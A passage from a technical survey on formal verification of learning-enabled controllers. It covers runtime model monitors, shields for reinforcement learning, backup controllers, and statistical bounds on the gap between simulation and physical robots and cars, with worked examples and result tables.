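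The new proof no longer requires every ray to return correctly, but it does require the network to predict the faulty rays correctly. This condition is more realistic but still does not hold. The network predicted all 21 rays correctly in 87% of the scans it was trained on, and there was too little data to set some aside for testing. For some of the remaining scans, the controller's steering differed between the modelled scan and the real one by 30 degrees, its full range. A proof that allowed any few rays to fail would not depend on such predictions, but it would have to cover many more cases. Waite and colleagues left testing the controller with the denoiser on the physical car to future work.

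Two papers from 2025 continue this work with simulated racing cars. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* reuses a DDPG controller from the original study and removes three or five rays, or adds random errors of up to a metre. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* also analyses TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The paper uses real images to model the network's errors separately for bright and dark conditions, so an engineer can see whether the system is reliable in only one of them, which a single average would hide.

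In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (June 2026), Corsi, Kim and Fox report moving a partly verified controller from simulation to a physical indoor robot without retraining. A large network interprets camera images and instructions and produces a summary. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, chooses the final action from that summary and 11 LiDAR distances. They verified only the small network, for every summary it could receive. The property concerns single decisions, such as not moving forward when the LiDAR readings show an obstacle close ahead, rather than whole runs of the closed loop.

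Reflections also caused problems for this robot, and software corrects missing and reflected rays before they reach the small network. The proof does not cover that software. If the software fails to restore a wall missing from the readings, the small network can move the robot towards the wall without violating the verified property, because the property refers to the reported distance, not the true one.

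## Monitors that check the model while the system runs

In the racing-car study, the researchers learned why verified cars had hit walls by examining recordings after the crashes. In principle, a program on the car could have compared each new scan with the one the proof model predicted, and stopped the car when the two disagreed. Such a monitor can show during a run whether the proof still applies, though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

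### From a proof to two checks

A monitor that checks only the safety property detects the problem too late, because by the time the distance to an obstacle reaches zero, the car has hit it. Checking the loop invariant, which for the braking car means having enough room to stop, is also too late, because the proof no longer guarantees safety once the invariant fails. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead checks each change of state. It derives a formula that is true only if the proof model could have produced the change that the sensors just measured.

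The safety theorem concerns all runs of the program `{ctrl; plant}*`, but the monitor only has to check whether at least one run leads from the last measured state to the new one. An on-board computer can't easily check this from the program, which contains a loop, free choices and differential equations, so a theorem prover reduces the problem to arithmetic before the car drives.

Take the toy car from the first section, which either accelerates at a rate A or coasts. Let p₀ and v₀ be its last measured position and speed, p₁ and v₁ the new ones, a₁ the acceleration that the controller chose, and t the time between the measurements. The prover simplifies the problem in four steps:

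1. If a single round of controller and plant explains the change, the repeated program explains it too, so the prover drops the loop.
2. The choice between accelerating and coasting becomes two cases, and only one of them has to fit.
3. The prover solves the differential equations. After T seconds, the speed is v₀ + a₁T and the position is p₀ + v₀T + a₁T²/2.
4. Some duration T has to give the measured values. The car has a clock, so the prover replaces T with the measured time t.

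The conditions that remain depend on measurements, so nobody can prove them in advance. They form the model monitor, which accepts the change if t ≥ 0 and one of these two lines is true:

- `a₁ = A and v₁ = v₀ + A·t and p₁ = p₀ + v₀·t + A·t²/2`
- `a₁ = 0 and v₁ = v₀ and p₁ = p₀ + v₀·t`

With A = 2 m/s², a car that starts at 10 m/s and accelerates for half a second should reach 11 m/s and travel 5.25 m. If it coasts, it should stay at 10 m/s and travel 5 m. A measured speed of 10.6 m/s fits neither case, perhaps because the road slopes or the tyres slip.

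The controller monitor has to give its verdict before the command reaches the motor, so it can't wait for the plant to move. In the model, the differential equations may run for zero seconds, which allows the prover to skip them. This leaves

`p₁ = p₀ and v₁ = v₀ and (a₁ = A or a₁ = 0)`

The software may therefore choose either acceleration, but it may not choose any other value or change the recorded position and speed.

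The toy car's only safety property is that it never rolls backwards, so both actions are always acceptable. For the car with an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s² and a new action computed every 0.1 s, the controller monitor would permit holding the speed only if d − 0.1v ≥ v²/16. At 20 m/s, the distance d must be at least 27 m. The monitor applies the same test whether the proposed action comes from a hand-written program or a large neural network.

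Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the model monitor has accepted every change of state since an allowed start, the current state is safe. The model therefore has to be right only about the steps this car has taken, at the moments when it took measurements, whereas the offline theorem requires the model to be right about every state the car might enter.

The checks also require little computation. In four case studies, including a cruise control and a ground robot, the controller monitors contained between 12 and 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and the faster version of the software generated each monitor in less than 24 seconds. Because computers round numbers, the monitors calculate with intervals that always contain the exact values.

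In a simulation of a water tank, the two monitors caught different problems. The tank is one unit high and must not overflow, and its controller sets the flow every two seconds. Four seconds into the run, the controller issued an unsafe inflow command, and the controller monitor replaced it before it took effect. At 12 seconds, water unexpectedly began entering at an extra 0.05 units per second. The controller's command was acceptable, so the controller monitor could not detect the problem. The model monitor detected it at the next check, two seconds later, when the extra water had raised the level by a tenth of the tank's height. The fallback action kept the tank from overflowing, but Mitsch and Platzer note that this worked because the disturbance was small.

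### Learning with the monitors on

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer built both monitors into reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, Justified Speculative Control, works as follows:

1. It stores the starting state as both the previous and the current state, and records "do nothing" as the last action. The model monitor accepts this, since nothing has changed.
2. It repeats the remaining steps until the run ends.
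3. It applies the model monitor to the previous state, the last action and the current state.
4. If the monitor accepts the change, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
5. If the monitor rejects the change, the learner may choose any action at all, including those that the model rules out as unsafe.
6. The algorithm stores the current state as the previous one, carries out the action and observes the new state.
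7. It updates the learner's table or network with the result.

The restrictions are lifted because an observation has just refuted the model they come from, so there is no longer a proof that obeying them is safe. Mitsch and Platzer instead switch to a fail-safe action, which looks clearly better for the braking car. Full braking on a wet road may not be enough, but it is still the best available action, and a learner with a free choice might accelerate. Lifting the restrictions makes more sense when the supposedly safe action does harm, for instance if hard braking on ice sends the car into a spin.

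The algorithm's safety theorem assumes that the usual safety formula has been proved for the model and that the environment is "accurately modeled". The second premise means that whenever the model's controller permits an action in some state, the plant equations allow the state that actually follows. This is conformance, limited to permitted actions. If both premises hold, every state the learner visits is safe, whichever learning algorithm it uses and however badly it chooses at first.

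In an accurately modelled environment, the model monitor never rejects a change, so the theorem doesn't cover the learner's free choices in step 5. The theorem also allows for the controller monitor permitting no action. The formal process then ends, but a car on a road would still have to do something.

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm in the simulated cruise-control task described in the first section. The learner could accelerate, brake or hold its speed relative to the car ahead. They checked the trained policy from the same 12,848 starting states. They then repeated the experiment with a fault that shifted the distance between the cars by two units with a probability of 5%. After 100,000 training steps, the results were:

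| Learner | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed it steadily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitored, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Monitored, with faults | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Ordinary, with faults | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored learner never crashed when the model was accurate, as the theorem requires. But it lost the lead car from 96% of the starting states, so it would be useless as a cruise control. Fulton and Platzer's results show that it fell behind more often than the ordinary learner, although they write the opposite. Among the starts that did not end in a crash, the ordinary learner followed steadily in 3.1% and the monitored one in 3.7%. The monitors seem mainly to have turned crashes into cases of falling behind, and did little to improve the learner's following.

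The comparison also overstates the benefit of the monitors, because the ordinary learner hardly learned anything. It crashed from 10,644 starting states after 1,000 training steps and from almost as many after 100,000.

The runs with faults violate the theorem's second premise, so the theorem does not guarantee the low number of crashes. Fulton and Platzer attribute all of the monitored learner's crashes to the injected faults. The learner's caution probably helped limit crashes, since a car that has dropped far behind can lose two units of distance without hitting anything.

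They also tried giving the learner a goal for when the model is wrong. They replaced the monitor's yes-or-no output with a distance from the nearest behaviour the model allows, and rewarded the learner for reducing it. The number of crashing states was 2 instead of 3 with a 5% perturbation, 16 instead of 18 at 25%, and 34 instead of 41 at 50%. The direction is encouraging, but the counts are small. If crashes were independent chance events, the difference between 34 and 41 would not be unusual.

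### Keeping several models

A learner with only one model has no guidance once an observation refutes that model. In 2019, Fulton and Platzer proposed starting with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. After every step, the algorithm discards the candidates whose model monitor rejects the latest change. The learner then chooses only among actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates.

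Suppose the candidate models for the braking car are a dry road, where it decelerates at 8 m/s², and a wet one, where it decelerates at 5 m/s². To be safe under both, the car has to start braking at 42 m. If it tests its brakes for 0.1 s while it is still far away, its speed should drop from 20 m/s to 19.2 m/s on the dry road or 19.5 m/s on the wet one. A reading of 19.2 m/s rules out the wet road, so a car travelling at 20 m/s can wait until 27 m to brake.

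If the car holds its speed, every observation fits both candidate models and the car must stay cautious. A second version of the algorithm gives priority to actions that can rule out a candidate, provided those actions are safe under every candidate. Fulton and Platzer prove that if a safe test exists in every state for every wrong candidate, the probability that a given wrong candidate has not been ruled out approaches zero.

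The safety guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is accurate. An accurate model explains every observation, so the algorithm never discards it, and every action the learner takes is safe under it. That model must also stay accurate. If the car rules out the wet-road model and then reaches a wet stretch, the proof no longer applies.

An incomplete list of candidate models can be dangerous. Suppose the true deceleration is 6 m/s². The brake test then gives 19.4 m/s, which fits neither candidate, so the algorithm discards both. As written, it now permits every action, because it has no models left to rule any out. A car that kept to the wet-road rule would have been safe.

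At least one action must also be safe under every remaining candidate model. There may be no such action even when each model has a safe action of its own. For example, if an approaching aircraft at the same altitude may either climb or descend, descending might be safe in the first case and climbing in the second, with no action safe in both.

Fulton and Platzer wrote programs that generate candidate models by changing a model's equations, control rules and proof together. One adds a disturbance to the equations, another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and a third fits linear equations to recorded data. Engineers still have to choose which changes to consider.

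In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The factor stayed constant within each episode (a training run of up to 100 steps) but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, the algorithm never violated the safety property, had 204 fewer crashes than the 2018 algorithm and earned more reward. The experiment confirms that the method works when the correct model is on the list, but does not test cases where it is missing.

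### Shields and backup controllers

Researchers outside Platzer's group usually call this kind of safety filter a shield. It blocks actions that would violate a formally stated safety property, during training, afterwards or both. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how engineers compute a shield from the safety property and a symbolic model of the environment, typically a Markov decision process (the states, actions and probabilities from the first section) or a game that involves chance.

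Reinforcement learning researchers have rarely used shields, although the theory is well developed. A shield needs a symbolic model that leaves out irrelevant details but keeps those that matter for safety, and writing one takes considerable expertise. The 2026 work connects the tool tempestry to Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning. This makes a shield easier to install, but someone still has to supply an accurate model.

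Many shields are tables that list the safe actions for every state. Such a table must divide continuous quantities such as speed into a finite number of cells, which loses precision and becomes impractical with many variables. ModelPlex uses formulas instead of a table, but a person usually has to help with the proof.

Blocking an action helps only if a safe action can replace it. An older design called Simplex pairs an experimental controller with a highly reliable one and switches to the reliable one when the experimental one misbehaves. According to Mitsch and Platzer, Simplex reacts mainly to timing faults and violations of the controller's specification, and engineers have to verify the reliable controller by another method. ModelPlex adds a check on the plant.

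*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) uses a family of simple backup controllers, each of which multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. It uses several because a drone, for example, may need different responses to wind from different directions. The software searches for a sequence of these controllers that keeps the system safe for a set number of steps, and stores the states the system can reach under that sequence.

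During operation, the shield calculates which states the neural network's next action could lead to. If they all lie within the stored set, or within the original set of starting states, the backup could still take over from there, so the shield lets the network act. Otherwise, the backup acts.

This approach handled models with more than 800 dimensions, whereas the closed-loop verifiers discussed earlier struggle with a twelve-variable quadrotor and a small network. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 800-dimensional models were linear, with bounded noise. But it shows the main advantage of a backup controller. The proof only has to cover that simple controller, however large or opaque the network is.

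### A shield that loosens as it learns

A shield designed for the worst case limits performance unnecessarily when conditions are better. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove safety using bounds on unknown quantities, such as braking strength, and the software can tighten these bounds during a run. If the braking car starts with a guaranteed deceleration of 5 m/s² and measurements later raise this to 7.5 m/s², the braking point moves from 42 m to about 29 m. The existing proof still applies because it covers every value of the bound.

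Measurements contain noise, so any bound calculated from them may be wrong. Engineers set a safety budget, the total probability of error they accept, and each new bound uses part of it. The learner chooses when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must choose before it has access to their values, and it can't reuse them for a later bound. Otherwise it could select the most favourable of many noisy readings, and the bound would be wrong more often than the budget allows.

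The method also covers quantities that vary from place to place. In one task, a train must stop before the end of a track with an unknown slope. The proof assumes a limit on how quickly the effect of the slope can change, which in one experiment was 0.0025 m/s² per metre. A bound measured at one point is therefore weaker by 0.25 m/s² 100 m further on. The assumption is reasonable for a railway but would be harder to defend for the grip of a road with patches of ice.

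Feng and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with a fixed one and with an unshielded learner. Besides the trains, they tested a robot that has to find a bridge in the dark without falling into the river, and an aircraft that has to avoid an intruder that may or may not cooperate. The table gives averages over three runs. Neither shield allowed any crashes, so the crash columns show results only for the unshielded learner.

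| Task | Training crashes, no shield | Test crashes, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on one hill | 111 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 103 | 0 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on regular tracks | 94 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot at the river | 326 | 0.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft | 987 | 25 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

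These learners used a modern algorithm with neural networks, so they are a much better comparison than the 2018 table. By the end of training, the unshielded networks were fairly safe in every task except the aircraft one, with at most about one crash in 10,000 test steps. The shield therefore made the largest difference during training, which matters if a machine has to learn on a physical system rather than in a simulator. The fixed shield greatly reduced reward in every task. The adaptive shield recovered most of that loss and added no more than 15% to the training time.

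In every task except the single-hill one, the guarantee was a crash probability of at most one in ten million per episode. The experiments are far too small to check this figure, which would take about 30 million episodes without a crash by the 3/F rule from the RAND calculation. The figure comes from the proof, which assumes that the plant follows the model's equations for some values of the unknowns and that the measurement noise has the stated distribution. Feng and colleagues call this a compatible environment.

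A shield also affects what the network learns. When Feng and colleagues' shield overrides an action, the training data contain the action the network proposed with the result of the safe replacement. The network may therefore be rewarded for the unsafe action and keep proposing it. Xiong and Jagannathan record the replacement action instead. With either method, the guarantee covers the network and the shield together, so removing the shield after training would remove the guarantee.

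In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch considers frequent interference by monitors undesirable and proposes training the network to need less of it. A formula such as d − 0.1v ≥ v²/16 gives both a yes-or-no answer and a safety margin, which is the number of metres by which an action passes or fails. Adding this margin to the reward lets the learner find out that an action is dangerous without having to crash.

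The experiments described so far all took place in simulation. Fulton and Platzer (2019) translated the monitors into the simulator's programming language by hand, which could introduce errors that no proof covers. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem with a chain of proofs from the model to the executable program. The resulting controller and monitors ran on commodity robot hardware. With the software proved correct, safety depends on whether the physical surroundings match the model, and the monitors check this during the run.

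### When the alarm comes too late

Suppose the braking car has a model monitor and a perfect speedometer, but its model assumes the dry road and the car is on the wet one. In the worst case, it starts to brake 25 m from the obstacle. After 0.1 s, the model predicts a speed of 19.2 m/s, the speedometer shows 19.5 m/s, and the monitor raises the alarm. The obstacle is now 23 m away, and the car needs 38 m to stop. The brakes are already fully on, so no fallback can slow the car any faster, and it hits the obstacle at 12 m/s, the same speed as without a monitor.

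The monitor could not have raised the alarm sooner, because the road's grip had no visible effect while the car held its speed. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that, in general, violations of a model show up in their physical effects. Its recovery result depends on the fallback acting when the violation begins.

Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the physical system can deviate from the model without limit. When the deviation has a known limit, they add a third check, the prediction monitor, which tests whether an action would remain safe until the next control cycle under the worst permitted deviation. In a one-unit tank filled to 0.8, the controller monitor permits an inflow of up to 0.1 units per second for the next two seconds. If a disturbance can add another 0.05 units per second, the prediction monitor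 permits only 0.05.

Predicting one cycle ahead helps against a disturbance that the fallback can then correct. It would not protect the car in the rain, because the invariant itself assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s². The proof for that car needs to assume a lower deceleration, which its engineers need to determine by measurement.

### Wrong sensors and false alarms

A model monitor compares measurements with each other, so it can miss an error that affects all of them equally. If the car's distance sensor always reads 3 m too high, the change from one reading to the next is still correct, and the monitor accepts every step. The car brakes 3 m too late and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s on a dry road.

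When a measurement disagrees with the model, the monitor can't determine which is wrong. The software on ispace's Moon lander, for example, detected a disagreement but rejected the sensor that was right. Fallback actions can fail for the same reason if they rely on the faulty sensor or model.

Real measurements never match an equation exactly, so a monitor that checks for exact equality would raise the alarm constantly. Mitsch and Platzer warn that monitors derived from exact models would switch to the fallback rather often. Unnecessary full braking on a motorway is itself dangerous. They instead include the expected sensor errors and disturbances in the proof model, so that only larger deviations trigger the fallback.

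This tolerance has to appear in the proof as well as in the monitor. Suppose engineers add it only to the monitor, which then ignores differences of up to 0.4 m/s between the predicted and measured speed. In the rain, the car's speed differs from the prediction by only 0.3 m/s in each 0.1 s step, so the car crashes without any alarm. Comparing readings half a second apart would reveal a difference of 1.5 m/s, but by then the car would have travelled another 9 m. To make the original check meaningful, the proof would have to cover everything the monitor lets through. Even with a perfect speedometer, that includes a deceleration of only 4 m/s², which moves the braking point to 52 m.

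Mitsch suggests watching the safety margin for earlier signs of trouble. Engineers would record how large the margin usually is in simulation and compare it with the margin on the physical system. If a car that normally stopped 5 m short of obstacles in training now stops 2 m short, something has changed, even though every action still passes the controller monitor. Mitsch presents this as an open challenge. The comparison would detect only changes that affect ordinary driving before they cause an accident, such as brakes that wear down over months.

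## Measuring the gap and proving safety for a wider model

Engineers who know that their equations are slightly wrong can still prove something useful about the plant, provided they know how wrong the equations are. They add an unknown term to the proof model:

`x⁺ = f(x, u) + w, with |w| ≤ Λ`

Here f(x, u) is the next state that the original equations predict, and w is an unknown disturbance whose size is at most Λ. Engineers compare the predictions with measurements, choose a Λ at least as large as the differences, and prove the safety property for every sequence of disturbances within that bound. The equations can then be inexact, as long as their error never exceeds Λ.

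The disturbance stands for anything the equations leave out, such as friction, slack gears or a gust of wind. In the earlier one-neuron controller example, the state halves at every step, and values below 0.2 are unsafe. If the state starts in [1, 2], the next state of the wider model lies in [0.5 − Λ, 1 + Λ]. If measurements support Λ = 0.25, one step is provably safe. If they require Λ = 0.35, no proof exists, because an allowed disturbance takes the state from 1 to 0.15.

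### Reachset conformance

Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, give a precise definition of what the wider model has to achieve. A test case consists of a planned starting state and a planned series of inputs. For each test case m and time step k, the physical system can produce a certain set of outputs, meaning measurable quantities such as position. The model is reachset-conformant if its own reachable set of outputs always contains that set:

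`Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(system) ⊆ Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(model) for every k and every m`

Safety properties therefore transfer from the model to the system. If a verifier has shown that the model's set contains no collision, the system can't collide at that time, because all its outputs lie in that set. Containment is also necessary in general, because if the system can produce an output outside the model's set, the property "this output never occurs" is true of the model but false of the system.

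Verifiers usually compute over-approximations. If engineers check their measurements against an over-approximated set, the later proof has to use the same algorithm or a coarser one, because a tighter algorithm could prove safety for a set that excludes some measurements that passed the check.

A single measurement outside the model's reachable set refutes conformance, but no finite number of measurements inside the set can establish it. There are infinitely many test cases, and the system may respond differently to the same test case each time.

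### Half a million test cases from one robot arm

*Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) shows that a model can agree with a large amount of data and still fail later. The researchers recorded a six-joint robot arm making random movements for 33 minutes and 20 seconds. The arm's controller ran in 4-millisecond cycles, and the researchers started a new test case at every sampling instant, which gave 497,880 test cases for each joint.

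They compared six candidate models. The simplest described only the motion of the joints. The most detailed also included the software that estimates joint speeds, and a one-cycle delay in each direction between the controller and the joints. For each model, a linear program (an optimization problem that computers can solve quickly and exactly) found the smallest disturbances for which every measurement fell inside the reachable sets. All six models therefore conformed to the same data, but the simple ones needed larger disturbances. For the first joint, the total size of the reachable sets was about 15 times larger with the simplest model than with the most detailed one.

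The researchers then let an optimizer choose the controller's gains, which set how strongly it reacts to an error. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a position gain about 27 times higher than the most detailed model did. The real arm became unstable when it used gains chosen from the models that omitted the delay. Refitting those models to the new data required disturbances so large that the optimizer could no longer find an acceptable controller. The most detailed model conformed to the new data for all six joints on the first attempt.

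Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to two causes: reachset conformance does not transfer stability from a model to a physical system, and the original movements had not sufficiently excited the dynamics missing from the simple models. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly affects a gentle controller, but a forceful one acting on old measurements keeps correcting an error it has already removed.

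The half-million test cases also contain less information than the same number of independent cases would, because neighbouring cases share almost all their measurements and all the cases come from one set of hand-tuned gains. The optimizer then chose new gains for which the model's predictions were too optimistic, much as reinforcement learning exploits errors in a simulator. To correct this, Liu and colleagues run each new controller on the arm, add the measurements to the data, and repeat until the new data conform. They warn that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the hardware and the operator.

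### A bound from random samples

Liu and colleagues did not calculate how likely their disturbance bounds were to cover new data. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did so for a single time step. They define the gap as a number Λ that satisfies

`Λ ≥ ‖O(x₀, u) − f(M(x₀), u)‖ for every starting state x₀ and command u`

O(x₀, u) is the state measured on the physical robot after one step of the model. M picks out the parts of the robot's state that the model describes. For example, a four-legged robot has many moving joints, but the model represents it as a unicycle with only a position and a heading.

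It is impossible to measure the error for every state and command, so they draw N pairs independently from a fixed probability distribution and measure the error for each. Finding the smallest Λ that covers all N errors is an optimization problem with one unknown, and its solution is the largest observed error. They prove, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, that the error for a new pair from the same distribution will be no larger than Λ with probability at least 1 − ε.

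Let q be the error that a new sample exceeds with probability ε. The largest of N observed errors is below q only if all N are, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Otherwise, a new sample's error exceeds the largest observed one with probability at most ε. The confidence, 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, accounts for the risk that the N samples had unusually small errors. The argument works for any error distribution, as long as the new sample comes from the same one.

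Akella and colleagues tested the method on the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory with small wheeled robots, and on a quadruped. For each sample, they sent the robot to a random point, stopped it there and gave it a random command. On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a bound of 0.198 on the gap, which covers a new sample with probability 99.5% at 95% confidence. This bound exceeded the 99.5% cutoff calculated from all 2,400 samples they took. For the quadruped, 100 samples gave a bound that covers a new sample with probability 97% at the same confidence.

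They then added random disturbances of up to the measured size to the unicycle model and searched for controllers that could steer around obstacles to a goal. For the controllers they chose, 300 random simulated runs were enough to show a success rate of at least 99%, again at 95% confidence. Without further tuning, the controllers succeeded on the physical robots in all 40 Robotarium runs and all 10 quadruped runs, each with a new random layout.

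These results are encouraging, but the number of physical runs is small. By the same formula, 40 successes in 40 runs imply a success rate of at least 93% at 95% confidence, and 10 successes in 10 runs imply at least 74%.

The simulated runs also do not prove safety for every disturbance within the bound. The bound of 0.198 combines position errors in metres with heading errors in radians. Heading errors probably account for most of it, but the wider model also allows a position error of 0.198 m. A shift of that size in every 0.033 s step amounts to 6 m/s, while the robot's top speed is 0.2 m/s. No controller could avoid obstacles if such disturbances always pushed in the worst direction. In the simulations, they pushed in random directions and largely cancelled out.

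### From one time step to a whole run

For ε = 0.01 and 99% confidence, the number of samples N must satisfy 0.99ᴺ ≤ 0.01, so 459 samples are enough. But this covers only one time step, and a robot that takes 100 steps could exceed the bound at any of them. By the union bound, the probability that it does so at least once is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step. That sum is 100 × 1% = 100%, so it gives no guarantee. Keeping this sum at 1% requires ε = 0.0001 at each step.

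| Failure probability per step | Samples for 99% confidence | Limit on failure over 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 459 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 46,050 | 1% |

If each sample takes ten seconds, 459 samples take about 77 minutes and 46,050 take more than five days. In the simulations by Akella and colleagues, a run could last up to 200 steps. At 0.5% per step, the union bound over 200 steps is again 100%, and the quadruped's 3% per step is worse. Their theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a complete run, although the wider model may still be a good guide in practice.

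The union bound requires the state and command at each step to follow the same distribution as the samples, although the steps need not be independent of each other. On the Robotarium, each sample began after the robot had stopped near a random point. During operation, most steps begin with the robot already moving, and the controller chooses commands according to the situation. Suppose a new controller visits the states with large errors 50 times as often as the sampling did. Then the probability per step rises from 0.0001 to 0.005 and the limit over 100 steps rises from 1% to 50%, but the original data would not show either change.

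Engineers can avoid both problems by treating a complete run of the physical closed loop as one sample. If 459 independent runs all end without a collision, the probability of a collision is below 1% per run, at 99% confidence. This is the simplest form of statistical verification. At 100 steps per run, it takes 45,900 steps, almost the same number as the union bound requires, and it needs no model. The data also come from the states that this controller visits.

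The tests have to risk real collisions, and the result applies to only one controller in one range of situations. After retraining, engineers have to start counting clean runs again from zero. A 1% chance of collision per run would be far too high for a car, and showing a chance of one in a million takes about three million clean runs even at 95% confidence. Measuring the gap is easier because a robot can do it in an empty room, and engineers can reuse the measurements for other controllers and obstacles. But reusing them breaks the assumption that the system will operate in conditions like those sampled.

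### Fitting several uncertainties at once

A single Λ is a crude description of a machine whose position sensor, motors and speed estimates have errors of different sizes. Lützow and Althoff fit a separate range for each source of uncertainty. They fitted a model of EDGAR, an automated research car, to 84 recordings of six time steps each, then tested it on 304 other recordings of ten steps each. The model's reachable sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements. When they also estimated parameters such as the wheelbase from the data, coverage fell to 93.6%.

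Enlarging all the ranges by 20% raised the two figures to 99.2% and 97.6%, and tripling the ranges captured every measurement. Lützow and Althoff attribute the need for such a large factor to outliers, and suggest that removing them would help. Removing them is reasonable if they are sensor faults that the controller will never act on. Otherwise, an outlier may be the only record of a rare and dangerous behaviour.

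*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) presents ConfID, a method that provides the guarantee for new data that the 2024 method lacked. ConfID keeps the engineers' equations and adds adjustable ranges for the starting state, inputs, disturbances and sensor noise. A linear program then chooses the ranges that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still accounting for every recorded run.

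The user can choose among three kinds of conformance. Reachset conformance is checked at each time step separately, which is enough for avoiding collisions, but it can allow sequences that never happen. For example, if a random nudge moves a resting pendulum left or right and it stays there for the next step, the reachable set contains both positions at both steps, so it also allows a jump from left to right. A property about the order of events, such as "after an alarm, the arm slows down", requires trace conformance, where the model can reproduce every complete series of outputs. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the internal states as well. In one test on a simulated quadrotor, this made the sets 1.67 times larger in each output dimension.

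The guarantee depends on the number of adjustable ranges, d, and the number of recorded runs, n. On average, the fitted model covers a new run with probability at least

`1 − d/(n + 1)`

This is because, when the model is fitted to n + 1 runs, at most d of them determine the result, and removing any one of the others would leave the model unchanged. If one of the n + 1 runs is picked at random and treated as the new run, the model fitted to the remaining n can miss that run only if it is one of those d.

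With d = 5 and n = 500, the average coverage is at least 99%. Lützow and colleagues also give a stronger statement for these values, that the coverage is at least 95% with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs in total. Each added range makes the model more flexible but requires more data.

Since each sample is a whole recording, the guarantee covers all time steps in a recording together, without a union bound. However, the recordings are short. For a KUKA industrial robot, Lützow and colleagues used 200 half-second windows. The theoretical lower bound on average coverage was 97%, and the trace-conformant models covered 98% of the windows not used for fitting.

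Those windows came from the same 34 movements used for fitting, so the 98% is weak evidence about movements unlike them. The measurements had also been filtered to remove fast vibrations, and the guarantee applies only to the filtered signals. The main limitation, as Lützow and colleagues state, is that the data must be independent samples from the conditions in which the model will later be used, so the guarantee does not hold when operating conditions change.

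### Bounds that depend on the state

A car's equations may be accurate at low speed but inaccurate in a fast bend. A single error bound for all states must be large enough for the bend, so it is looser than necessary everywhere else. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) replaces the single bound with a gap function γᵢ(x, u), which limits the error in each state variable i separately and can vary with the state x and the command u.

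The method covers the whole range of states with small balls of radius r and measures the error at the centre of each ball for every possible command. An optimizer then fits a simple formula that is at least as large as every measured error. To cover the states between the centres, the method adds L × r, where L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly the error and the fitted formula can change from one state to another.

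For the angular velocity of a pendulum, the fitted formula reached at most 0.0245 rad/s. With L = 7.4 and r = 0.0056, the allowance for unmeasured states adds 0.0414, nearly two thirds of the total bound of 0.0659. Doubling the radius to 0.011 raised the bound to 0.20. Smaller balls give a tighter bound, but the number needed grows quickly. Even for this pendulum, with two state variables and narrow ranges, a radius of 0.0022 requires more than 26,000 balls, with 25 commands to try in each.

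In return, the bound applies to every state in the region, however often a new controller visits it, which avoids the main weakness of random sampling. Sangeerth and colleagues describe the guarantee as 100% correct, but they estimate L from finite data, and an error that changes abruptly between two measured states would invalidate the bound.

Such jumps are common when a robot touches something. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, handle them with a model that has one set of equations for free motion and another for contact, with separate uncertainties for each set and for the moment of switching. They collected data from two physical robots, each of which struck a rigid surface five times at each of seven speeds between 0.1 and 0.25 m/s.

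The 2024 work on gap functions used the simulators PyBullet and Gazebo as the "real" system and compared simple equations with them, on the assumption that the simulators resemble reality closely. The results show that a controller can be adapted from one model to a better one. The gap between Gazebo and a physical robot needs to be measured separately.

A sequel, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026), shows that the 2024 method can fail even in simulation. The method assumes that the same state and command always lead to the same next state, but Gazebo can also simulate random effects such as sensor noise. The researchers ran the earlier controller for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, 1,000 times from one starting point, and 44 runs ended in a collision.

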